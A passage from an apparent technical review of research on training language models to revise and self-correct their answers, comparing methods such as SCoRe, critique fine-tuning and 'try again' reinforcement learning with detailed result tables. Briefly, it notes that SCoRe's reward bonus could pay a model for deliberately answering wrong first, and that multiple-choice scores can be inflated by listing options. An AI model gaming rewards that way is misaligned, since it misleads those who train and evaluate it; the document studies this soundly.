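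First-pass accuracy depends heavily on the quality of those solutions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original solutions with GPT-4-turbo's, Mistral's average on seven single-question tests rose from 40.2% to 49.2%. Adding reflective sections to the original solutions raised it to 47.0%, and doing both raised it to 54.8%. Since GPT-4-turbo also wrote the alternative methods, part of RefAug's first-pass gain may come from the extra good solutions they contain.

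Each half of the reflective section helps on the first pass. The average on the seven tests was 45.1% with only the alternative methods and 44.2% with only the extensions, though the extensions alone made no difference on GSM8K itself. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these two versions on follow-up questions or error correction, where it would be most interesting to know which half produces the improvement.

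The first-pass gain was similar across three separately written sets of annotations, with averages between 46.4% and 47.0%. Reflective sections also helped in programming, where four models gained an average of 3.5 points, again on first answers only.

The paper also compares its best models with those from larger training efforts. Gemma-7B, trained on 30,000 examples with resampled answers and reflective sections, beat DeepSeek-Math, trained on 776,000, on the third turn (38.5% against 35.7%) and on error correction (81.1% against 74.3%). The GPT-4-turbo row in this comparison is mislabelled, since it gives the scores that Liang and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The two models differ by at most 2 points on these tasks, so the mislabelling doesn't affect the argument.

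### Putting the reflection before the answer

The most informative experiment changes only the order of the text. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to write the reflective section first and the answer after it:

P([r; a] | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

This model learns from the same words, but it isn't trained to continue after a finished answer. All three models in the table also had resampled answers in their training data.

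| Training | First pass (GSM8K) | Second turn | Third turn | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflective section | 66.2% | 34.3% | 23.6% | 72.1% |
| Reflection before the answer | 72.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 68.3% |
| Reflection after the answer | 72.9% | 44.9% | 36.2% | 80.2% |

The two orders give nearly the same accuracy on the first turn but differ by almost 16 points on the third. Neither better first answers nor the amount of text written by GPT-4-turbo can explain that difference. When the reflection came first, the model was 6.6 points better on the first turn than a model without reflective sections, but worse on later turns. This is good evidence that skill on later turns can change separately from skill on the first.

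It is less clear that the skill is reflection. The model with the reflection in front has to write it before every answer, which takes an average of 980 tokens. By the third turn, its conversation may be several times longer than one without reflections, and the extra length alone could make its answers worse.

The other model may also have learned just to keep going after an answer, which is simpler than reflecting. A team could test this by following each answer with an unrelated problem and its solution during training. If performance on later turns improved as much as it does with reflective sections, the content of the reflections would hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

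### Changing the annotator

GPT-4-turbo was a paid service, so the researchers also tried generating the reflective sections with Llama-3-70B, which anyone could download. They used the same instructions and the original solutions.

| Annotator | First pass (GSM8K) | Third turn | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 15.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60.1% | 27.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.0% | 23.9% | 50.0% |

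When Llama wrote the sections, training still produced the first-pass gain and about 70% of the gain on the third turn, but no gain in error correction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to reflect takes better data than training it to solve problems. That may be right, but they didn't report how many of Llama's sections contained errors. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions in the error-correction task, and a model trained on a GPT-4 model's writing may correct them more easily.

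Whatever the cause, a team that checked only first-pass accuracy would have judged Llama a good substitute. It would also be unwise to treat follow-up questions and error correction as measures of one ability, since here one improved by more than 8 points while the other did not change.

### Training on synthetic dialogues

A more obvious way to prepare a model for conversation is to train it on conversations. Liang and colleagues built a dataset called MathChat-sync by having GPT models turn existing mathematical questions and answers into realistic dialogues. GPT-4 wrote 16,132 of the 147,478 dialogues, and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the other 131,346.

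They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 540,000 mathematics problems, either alone or with other material. The general instructions in the table are 53,000 requests with good answers, mostly written by GPT-4. The general dialogues are 50,000 conversations on everyday topics.

| Training of Mistral-7B | First turn | Third turn | Error correction | Error diagnosis (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, before this training | 32.1% | 13.7% | 51.2% | 2.82 |
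| Mathematics problems | 70.2% | 24.6% | 70.2% | 1.60 |
| The same, with general instructions | 70.7% | 27.7% | 69.5% | 1.65 |
| The same, with general instructions and dialogues | 71.8% | 27.4% | 69.2% | 1.50 |
| Mathematics problems and MathChat-sync | 71.0% | 28.0% | 68.0% | 2.89 |

Training on MathChat-sync greatly improved error diagnosis. Models trained without it tended only to confirm that the user's solution was correct. But the original Mistral model had already scored 2.82, so the dialogues mostly restored an ability that training on problems had removed. Gemma-7B's score fell from 2.05 to 1.29 with problems alone but rose to 2.90 with the dialogues, above its original level. GPT-4 gave these scores, and it may have favoured models that had learned to write like GPT models.

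On follow-up questions, training on mathematical dialogues was hardly better than training on general instructions. Mistral scored 28.0% on the third turn with the dialogues and 27.7% with the instructions, and Gemma scored 32.6% with either. Liang and colleagues suggest that the added data helped because it contained longer texts, which taught the models to use more of the conversation history. If so, the texts don't have to be about mathematics.

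Training on MathChat-sync made error correction slightly worse, by 2.3 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma. These are the models that tried to improve the earlier attempt instead of starting again. Liang and colleagues suspect that errors in the unfiltered dialogues caused the drop. But the Mistral model solves 71% of the problems on its own, so working from a flawed solution can easily hurt its accuracy more than it helps.

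### Training on critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, deliberately showed the model wrong answers, which neither of the methods above does. They took 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites, about two-thirds of them mathematical, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer, judging whether it was correct and explaining why. The model sees the question q and the answer a and learns to write the critique c, so training raises P(c | q, a). GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the model practised both approving answers and objecting to them.

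When it is used, the model answers questions without criticising anything. The table compares its average score on six sets of mathematics problems with the score from ordinary fine-tuning on the same source.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average first-pass accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
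| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 57.1% |

Critiques are longer than answers, but a model trained on critiques of about the same length as the answers still scored 55.2%. A model trained on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 52.0%. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found faults in about 20%, such as missed errors or objections to correct steps.

All of these gains are on first answers. Wang, Yue and Chen also asked the trained model to criticise its own solution and try again if it found a mistake. With up to eight rounds of criticism, it scored 77.9% on MATH, compared with 78.8% for a single answer at the same sampling temperature. Criticism also lowered the score at the two higher temperatures they tried.

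Training on critiques made the model better at solving problems, but its judgments of its own answers were still unreliable. In one example, Chandra has four bowls and four glasses in matching colours, and the task is to count the possible pairs of a bowl and a glass. The model once answered 1 and approved that answer, although the question includes the example of a blue bowl with a yellow glass. Another time it gave the correct answer, 16, and then rejected it.

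In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report better results on another model's work, without using a stronger model as a teacher. They had reasoning models answer mathematics problems and criticise their own answers, and kept only the critiques that ended with the correct result. The models then trained on these critiques, with the question and answer as input. For comparison, other copies trained on an equal number of their own correct solutions.

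Average first-pass accuracy on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The copy trained on its own solutions reached 59.1%. The gains were smaller for a model twice that size (68.1% to 69.8%) and almost zero for one with 1.5 billion parameters (42.0% to 42.5%). The best mixture had two critiques of wrong answers for every critique of a right one, but the other mixtures scored within 1.5 points of it.

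The researchers also tested how well the 7-billion-parameter model could correct another model's answers. The other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, got 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of problems.

| Training of the corrector | Repaired | Lost | Right afterwards | Corrector's own first-pass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 6 | 55.6% |
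| Its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 | 60.2% |
| Critiques by the larger DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 60.2% |

Training raised the number of repairs without raising the number of losses, as expected of a better corrector, although different outcomes on a few problems would change this pattern. The last column makes the result look weaker. Even after training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques, the model ended with only 12 of the 30 problems right, whereas it would get about 18 right by ignoring the given solutions and solving the problems itself. The wrong solutions still seem to have misled it on many problems it could have solved alone.

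Wang, Song and colleagues also report that this model's "effective reflection ratio" rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on AIME 2024. They count words such as "Wait" in all the model's first-pass responses and calculate the share that occur in responses that end correctly. If every response contained the same number of these words, the ratio would equal the model's accuracy. It can therefore rise because the model solves more problems or writes fewer of these words when it fails, even if no "Wait" ever leads to a correction.

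### Training on revisions

Unlike a critique, a revision has to include a new solution. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) built revisions from a model's own attempts. The model answers a problem, and a program checks the result. If the answer is wrong, the program adds a sentence saying that the response is incorrect and that the model will start over. If the answer is right, it adds a sentence saying that the model will rephrase the solution. The model continues from there, and the researchers keep the example if the new answer is correct. They got 6,000 examples from 10,000 questions and 40,000 generated responses.

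The model was trained on each example in two ways at once. In one, the input includes the first attempt and the verdict on it, and the model learns to write only the revision. In the other, the input is only the question, and the model learns to write the first attempt, the verdict, and the revision. The second way teaches the model to write some wrong solutions, but always with a correction after them.

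He and colleagues trained other copies in only one of these ways to see what each contributed. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 1,000 attempts at AIME 2024 problems, telling it each time whether its first answer was right. The first column is an average over eight mathematics and programming tests.

| Training | Average first pass | AIME: first attempt | AIME: revised | Net share of wrong answers repaired |
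|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole sequence only | 56.4% | 65.4% | 67.9% | 7.2% |
| Revision only | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| Both | 57.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 15.0% |

Most of the first-pass gain comes from learning to write whole sequences, and most of the gain in revising comes from learning to write revisions. The comparison separates these effects because the two copies of the model learned from the same examples and differed only in which part of the text was input and which was output. This result also agrees with RefAug's experiment on order, in which the same words had different effects depending on what came before them.

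The last column is the rise in accuracy divided by the share of answers that were wrong at first. Any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones while rephrasing would lower this figure. The verdict signals when to start over, so the test doesn't show whether the model could recognise its own mistakes.

He and colleagues write that the trained model learned to correct its first attempt instead of just trying again, but they don't compare its revisions with fresh attempts at the same problems. In eight independent attempts, the fully trained model solved 86.7% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 66.7% in an average attempt. A fresh attempt would therefore also correct some of its wrong answers, perhaps as many as 15%.

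The training lengthened first answers from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500 because the model now often restarted in the middle of a solution. A second stage used the model as its own teacher, as *Found in Conversation* did, but gave the teacher copy the first attempt and the verdict instead of a complete list of facts. This stage shortened first answers to about 3,500 tokens and raised the average first-pass score to 60.3%. The net repair share was 16.7%.

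In a side experiment on arithmetic puzzles, filtering mattered more than Zhang and colleagues had expected for reflective sections. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of the puzzles before training, 52.9% after training on all its revisions, and 63.0% after training on only the correct ones. Training on its own correct first attempts gave 55.2%. The unfiltered revisions helped less than the correct first attempts, but they still helped, although He and colleagues describe them as harmful.

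*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes training examples that include feedback in the input. Each has a problem, a critique of a first response and the revised answer the model should produce. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains the model on both sides of a conversation between a student and a better-informed teacher. The model has to predict the teacher's critique without the teacher's extra information, and the aim is for it to act as its own teacher later. The trained models changed their answers more readily than the untrained ones, which tended to repeat theirs. This helps when the first answer is wrong, but could also lead a model to abandon a correct one.

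Training on examples of self-correction can also make a model try to correct itself more often without making its corrections better. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the researchers disturbed Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations so that its replies went off topic, and counted how often it stopped and tried again. They then fine-tuned it on replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They left the off-topic part out of the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. As the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, the model interrupted itself more and more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to be an improvement.

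## Training with reinforcement learning over several attempts

Reinforcement learning normally gives a model one attempt at each training problem and rewards it if the answer is right. The reward does not depend on what the model does after a wrong answer, and this training can leave the model prone to repeating it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model this way on mathematics problems and then allowed it five turns per problem, answering each mistake only with a request to try again. In about 70% of the problems it failed on all five turns, the model gave the same answer every time. In one example, the letters of the alphabet have values that follow a repeating pattern, and the model must find an unknown value X. Before reinforcement learning, the model tried several values, all wrong. Afterwards, it solved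 the wrong equation, X − 3 = −1, on the first turn and repeated the same working on the other four.

The 70% figure covers only problems the model never solved. That selection favours repetition, because a model that varies its answers will sometimes find the right one, and the problem is then excluded. Liu and colleagues also compared models from other teams before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the share of new answers fell with each of four training algorithms.

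| Training algorithm | Model size (parameters) | New answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on few answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent answers match with probability Σ q(y)². This is at least e^(−H), where H = −Σ q(y) log q(y) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If a model answers the shoe problem with $180 90% of the time and $360 otherwise, two of its answers will match 82% of the time. If it put 93% on $180 and the request to try again didn't change these probabilities, it would give $180 five times in a row in about 70% of conversations. Overconfidence alone could therefore produce the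 repetition.

Supervised fine-tuning on single attempts can also make a model repeat its first attempt when asked to revise it. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. When they then showed the model the chart its code had drawn and asked for changes, more than 80% of its second turns repeated the first.

### Why examples of corrections fell short

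SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to train correction directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a problem, told it that there "might be an error in the solution above", and asked it to correct the error, if any. The model got the same message whether its answer was right or wrong. During training, they scored the answers against an answer key but never told the model whether they were right.

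The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output. One method, STaR, trains on conversations in which the model corrected a wrong answer. Another, Pair-SFT, trains on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right to each method's training data. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 500 MATH problems.

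| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | Right at first | Repaired | Lost | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| STaR | 277 | 27 | 98 | 206 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 268 | 13 | 11 | 270 |
| Pair-SFT | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| SCoRe | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

STaR's training examples always went from a wrong answer to a right one, and the model trained on them changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both answers were right fixed this, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, adding such examples eliminated corrections.

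Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and those the model makes later. During Pair-SFT training, the model got steadily better at repairing a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at repairing its own new answers. The same happened in programming. A Pair-SFT model fixed 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% before training, but when it revised its own programs, it broke more correct ones than it fixed faulty ones. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model's skill with planted errors poorly predicts its skill with its own.

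The second cause is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then hardly change it. Reinforcement learning removes the first cause, since the model always trains on its own latest mistakes, but not this one. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, accuracy on both attempts rose together, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, answering $360 twice gets the same reward as correcting $180 to $360, and repeating a right answer is easier to learn than correcting a wrong one.

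### The two stages and the bonus

SCoRe's first stage makes that habit unavailable. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Training maximises the average of

r₂ − βD₁

where D₁ measures how far the model's first-answer probabilities have moved from their starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β is a weight large enough to keep them almost fixed. Since the first answers can hardly improve, the model can earn more only by doing better on the second attempt.

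The second stage trains both attempts together, with much weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. To stop the model from sliding back into repetition, the researchers add a bonus to the second answer's reward, so that the total is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α preferably above 1. The table uses α = 10.

| First answer | Second answer | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
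| $360 | $360 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $360 | $180 | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| $180 | $360 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| $180 | $300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus rewards correcting a wrong first answer and heavily penalizes changing a correct answer to a wrong one. With these totals, a model would get the most reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

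Tang and colleagues found another way to isolate the second attempt. In the first stage of their training, the model writes one attempt per chart and then several revisions of it, and the algorithm compares only the revisions with one another. The revisions all start from the same code, so none can score higher because of a better first attempt.

### How much of SCoRe's gain was repair?

After the second attempt, SCoRe's model had 115 more MATH problems right than the original model. Of these, 37 come from better first answers, 72 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 6 from correcting more wrong answers. But SCoRe's model had fewer wrong answers left to correct, so the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. The headline gain of 15.6 points in self-correction therefore comes mainly from the model learning to leave right answers alone. The original model had been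 unusually bad at this, perhaps because the message suggested an error every time.

The model trained with SCoRe finished with 322 right answers, compared with 300 if it had kept all its first answers. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts got 309 right at first but only 297 on the second attempt. Leaving out SCoRe's first stage reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Each reduction amounts to about ten problems, so it is weak evidence of what that part contributes.

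The programming results are better evidence of repair, because first-attempt accuracy hardly changed with training and most of the improvement came from new repairs. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems, then tested it on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Before training, the model got 88 problems right on its first attempt and 93 on its second, with 13 repairs and 8 losses. After training, it went from 86 to 106, with 25 repairs and 5 losses.

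The researchers also compared revision with repeated sampling on MATH. Choosing the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 first answers and one revision of each, also 32 answers in total, raised it by 10.5 points, so for this model a revision helped more than another independent attempt. They trained the model to make only two attempts, and further revisions might help less.

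### SCoRe under counter-arguments

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reimplemented SCoRe on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, as a baseline for their own method. Their test differs from Kumar and colleagues'. The model answers, reads an argument against its answer, judges the argument, and answers again. The argument may come from the model itself or from another model, and it may be right or wrong.

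SCoRe raised the accuracy of Qwen's first answers on nine benchmarks from 53.3% to 55.3%. Qwen's accuracy after reading its own counter-argument rose from 50.0% to 53.2%, and Gemma's rose from 19.9% to 31.5%. To see how much of this came from better decisions, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of a model the same first answers and the same arguments from an outside model. The gains nearly disappeared under these conditions. With arguments from Gemini-3.8-flash, the SCoRe-trained versions of Qwen and Gemma scored 51.6% and 52.1%, compared with 52.3% and 52.9% for the untrained models.

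A second analysis, on 327 questions with 17 sources of arguments, points the same way. The researchers sorted the cases by whether the model and its challenger were right. If π is the share of cases of one kind and r is how often the model ends on the right answer in them, the change in final accuracy splits into

Σ (change in π) × (old r) + Σ (new π) × (change in r)

The first sum measures how much a model gains from facing easier situations, mostly because its first answers are better. The second, called skill, measures how much it gains from handling the same kind of situation better. SCoRe's skill term was −1.3 points on Qwen and +0.2 on Gemma, and neither was a significant gain.

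This suggests that the skill SCoRe teaches is narrow. It is consistent with the original results, because SCoRe trains a model to recheck its answer after a vague warning and never includes an opposing argument.

Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model on arguments against its answers. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context without the answer key, judges whether that argument is valid, and answers again. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct first answer, usually 1 for a correct final answer, and 0.4 for judging the argument correctly. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.5 for rejecting a valid argument and giving a wrong final answer.

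| Model and training | Ends right when it was right and the challenger wrong | Ends right when it was wrong and the challenger right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% |

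Self-Disagreement made the models much better at keeping right answers and much worse at accepting valid corrections. A general tendency to keep any answer, right or wrong, explains only part of this change. For the untrained Qwen, the odds of keeping an answer were 6.0 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. SCoRe left this ratio at 6.0, and Self-Disagreement raised it to 9.1. First-answer accuracy also rose, from 53.3% to 55.6% on the nine benchmarks.

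Whether this tradeoff improves final accuracy depends on who challenges the model. Qwen gained 35.6 points in the first column and lost 30.8 in the second. At these rates, its final accuracy falls if cases where only the challenger is right outnumber cases where only Qwen is right by more than about 1.2 to 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the challenger, Gemma's final answer was right on 76.3% of questions before Self-Disagreement training and 72.3% after it. A team that expects expert users should be careful with this kind of reward.

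### Learning from "try again"

Liu and colleagues' own method, Unary Feedback as Observation, needs no written feedback and works with ordinary collections of problems. On turn t, the model's input, or *state*, is

sₜ = (q, a₁, f, a₂, f, …, aₜ₋₁, f)

where q is the question, the a's are its earlier answers and f is always the message "Try Again". A program checks each answer. If it is wrong, the program adds the answer and the message to the state, and the model has another turn. The run stops at the first right answer or at the turn limit, which is five in the main experiments.

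A right answer on turn t earns γᵗ, counting turns from 1, and a run without one earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, the value used in their comparison of rewards, a right first answer is worth 0.5 and a right third answer 0.125. The program then subtracts a repetition penalty

λ(1 − E/T)

where T is the number of turns in the run, E is the number of different answers and λ sets the size of the penalty. There is also a small deduction for badly formatted replies. Here are some possible runs on the shoe problem, with λ = 0.1 chosen for illustration.

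| Answers | T | E | γᵗ | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $360 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $180, $300, $360 | 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| $180, $180, $360 | 3 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0.092 |
| Five different wrong answers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $180 five times | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

In the third run, the model solves the problem on its third turn after repeating $180 once. The penalty is 0.1 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.033, which reduces the reward from 0.125 to 0.092. The penalty has to stay small because if its weight λ, here 0.1, were above 0.375, this successful run would get a lower reward than a run with five different wrong answers.

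Correct first answers earn the largest rewards, so much of the training still aims at solving the problem on the first attempt. The decaying reward led to roughly 10% fewer attempts than a constant reward for any correct answer, with about the same success rate. During training, the share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90%.

This method doesn't teach a model to keep a right answer. The run ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so "Try Again" always follows a mistake, and the best response is always to change the answer. A model trained this way may do badly when a user questions a right answer.

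### What success within five turns measures

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for success within five turns. All the trained models learned from reworded MATH problems, and the mathematics rows show their results on held-out problems from the same collection.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Single-attempt training | "Try again" training |
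|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TheoremQA | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 62.5% | 50.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | 29.7% | 44.5% | 39.8% |

The new training added 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B's score on HotpotQA fell by 4.7 points, although the researchers describe the gains in other subjects as consistent. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA instead, its success rate on GSM8K was 4.1 points lower with "try again" training than with single-attempt training.

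Training over several turns does not seem to have reduced accuracy on the first attempt. Models trained with one, five and ten turns performed similarly when the researchers allowed only one turn, and the gap between them widened as the number of allowed turns increased. The gain on mathematics therefore comes mostly from later attempts.

It is also a gain over repeated sampling, if the researchers describe the baseline correctly. They say that the single-attempt model gave five independent answers and succeeded if any was right, but their table labels all the results as five-turn success rates. If that model instead answered over five turns, its tendency to repeat itself would explain part of the gap. Even with independent answers, the comparison is between two different models, and it would help to know how the "try again" model does with five independent attempts.

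Liu and colleagues argue that answering in sequence can always match independent sampling, because a model can ignore its earlier answers if they don't help. This is true of the best possible model, but training may not find that model. The advantage they derive comes from ruling out failed answers, which requires very little reflection. Suppose the correct answer is $360, and a model answers $180 with probability 60%, $360 with 30% and $300 with 10%. Five independent attempts would include the correct answer 83% of the time. If the model answered in sequence and never repeated an answer, it would be certain to succeed within three turns, even without understanding why $180 was wrong.

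On four-option tests such as MMLU and GPQA, a model can get a perfect score within five turns by naming the options one by one, as it could in the text-only version of MINT. Random guessing, with repeats allowed, would get 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the questions right. Single-attempt training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU score to 66.8%, which is below that level, and also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score, probably because the models had become less likely to try another option. The rise to 85.2% on MMLU after "try again" training may only mean that the model tried more options, so it is weak evidence of reflection.

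The mathematics results are harder to explain this way, since the model can't list the possible answers. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested the model over five turns with either the "try again" message or a blank in its place, and success was over 8% higher with the message. The model did respond to being told it was wrong, though perhaps only by choosing a different answer.

### Three designs from 2026

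Later methods differ in what they reward and in whether they aim to improve revisions or first answers. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He and colleagues) trains a model on its own revisions, then trains it to answer as a reviser would. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for fixing its own earlier mistakes one at a time. *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for solving problems with another model's failed solution in view. The table compares first-pass accuracy with that of ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning.

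| Method | Sizes trained (parameters) | First-pass test | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Distillation Zero | 4 and 7 billion | Eight mathematics and programming sets, 4B model | 53.1% | 60.3% |
| REVES | 3 to 7 billion | LiveCodeBench programming, 7B model | 18.0% | 18.9% |
| ReflectRL | 1.5 to 8 billion | Six mathematics sets, 7B model | 37.0% | 42.4% |

#### Self-Distillation Zero

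Self-Distillation Zero puts the verdict on each attempt into the text that the reviser reads instead of using it as a reward, so strictly speaking it isn't reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a copy of the model acts as the reviser and teaches the model. The reviser's probabilities for each token give the model much more information than a single verdict would. For wrong attempts, most of the difference between the reviser and the model it teaches was in a small fraction of the tokens. In the paper's example, these tokens included the faulty step.

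He and colleagues measured solving and revising separately, unlike most work in this area. The first stage of training improved both. The second stage further raised accuracy on the first attempt and preserved the model's ability to revise. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 5.3 points between attempts after the second stage, compared with 5.0 after the first. Without the first stage, the second barely improved solving or revising.

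The comparison model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 15,000 questions, using a similar number of generated tokens. It was trained for only one pass through the data, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might improve it.

#### REVES

REVES is motivated by a problem with rewarding whole runs. If a model answers $180, then $300, then the correct $360, ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns credits all three answers for the final success, including the two wrong ones. The misplaced credit averages out over many runs, but it makes the training signal noisy.

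The researchers instead split the chance of success into separate steps. For a limit of K attempts, it is

Σ P(no right answer before attempt t) × P(attempt t is right)

summed from t = 1 to K, where the second probability assumes that the earlier attempts failed. If a model solves 40% of problems at first, then 25% of what remains, then 20% of what still remains, it succeeds on 40% + 15% + 9% = 64% within three attempts. Better revision raises the later terms even if the first stays the same.

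In each round of training, the model revises its answers repeatedly, and the program keeps the runs that begin with a wrong answer and end with a correct one. It turns each wrong answer in these runs into a new task of revising that answer. It also creates tasks in which the model must judge whether an answer from the run is correct. The model then trains on these tasks and the original problems with ordinary single-attempt rewards. The program has to collect new mistakes each round because the old ones become uninformative once the model stops making them.

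With up to 32 attempts and feedback from public test cases, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 23.0% after ordinary training and 25.5% after training on whole runs. First-pass accuracy was 18% to 19% for all three, so it can't explain the gain.

When the REVES model wrote independent programs and a scorer chose the best, it solved 29.3% of problems, almost exactly what it achieved by revising. After ordinary training, the model did clearly better with independent programs (27.8%) than with revisions (23.0%). REVES therefore seems mainly to have helped revising catch up with independent sampling, rather than surpass it.

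On mathematics, the REVES model's gains depend heavily on access to an answer key. When the run stopped as soon as an answer matched the key, the model solved 45.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 32 attempts, compared with 33.5% for ordinary training, even though its first-attempt accuracy was lower (14.9% against 17.9%). On MATH, it reached 94.7% against 85.9%. But when it had up to four attempts and used its own confidence to decide when to stop, its MATH score was 76.2%, slightly below its first-attempt accuracy of 76.8% and below the ordinary model's 78.6%. Although it had become better at eventually producing a right answer, it couldn't reliably recognize that answer on these problems.

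#### ReflectRL

Bi and colleagues argue that revising a flawed attempt can be easier than solving a hard problem from scratch. They collected 69,000 incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the one they were training. The model being trained makes eight attempts at each problem. Early in training, the prompts for some attempts include one of these incorrect solutions and an instruction to find and fix its errors, while the other prompts contain only the problem. The same program scores all the attempts. The share of prompts with an incorrect solution gradually falls to zero, so by the end of training the model works from the problem alone, as it will in use.

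The evidence for their claim mostly concerns which model wrote the attempt. Failed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model considerably, but the model's own failures helped only a little, and failures by a weaker model made it do worse. The model also did worse than it did without help when it was shown DeepSeek-R1's solutions with their text shuffled, or only their final answers. According to a scoring model, DeepSeek-R1's failures stayed correct for longer before going wrong. Much of the advantage seems to come from borrowing a stronger model's good steps, as small models probably did with GPT-4's wrong solutions in MathChat. Some of the 69,000 may even be right answers in a form that the checking program misread.

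The errors themselves seem to help, since the model did best with both the correct opening and the faulty part. Fully correct solutions helped at first but were worse for training in the long run, as the model's accuracy later collapsed.

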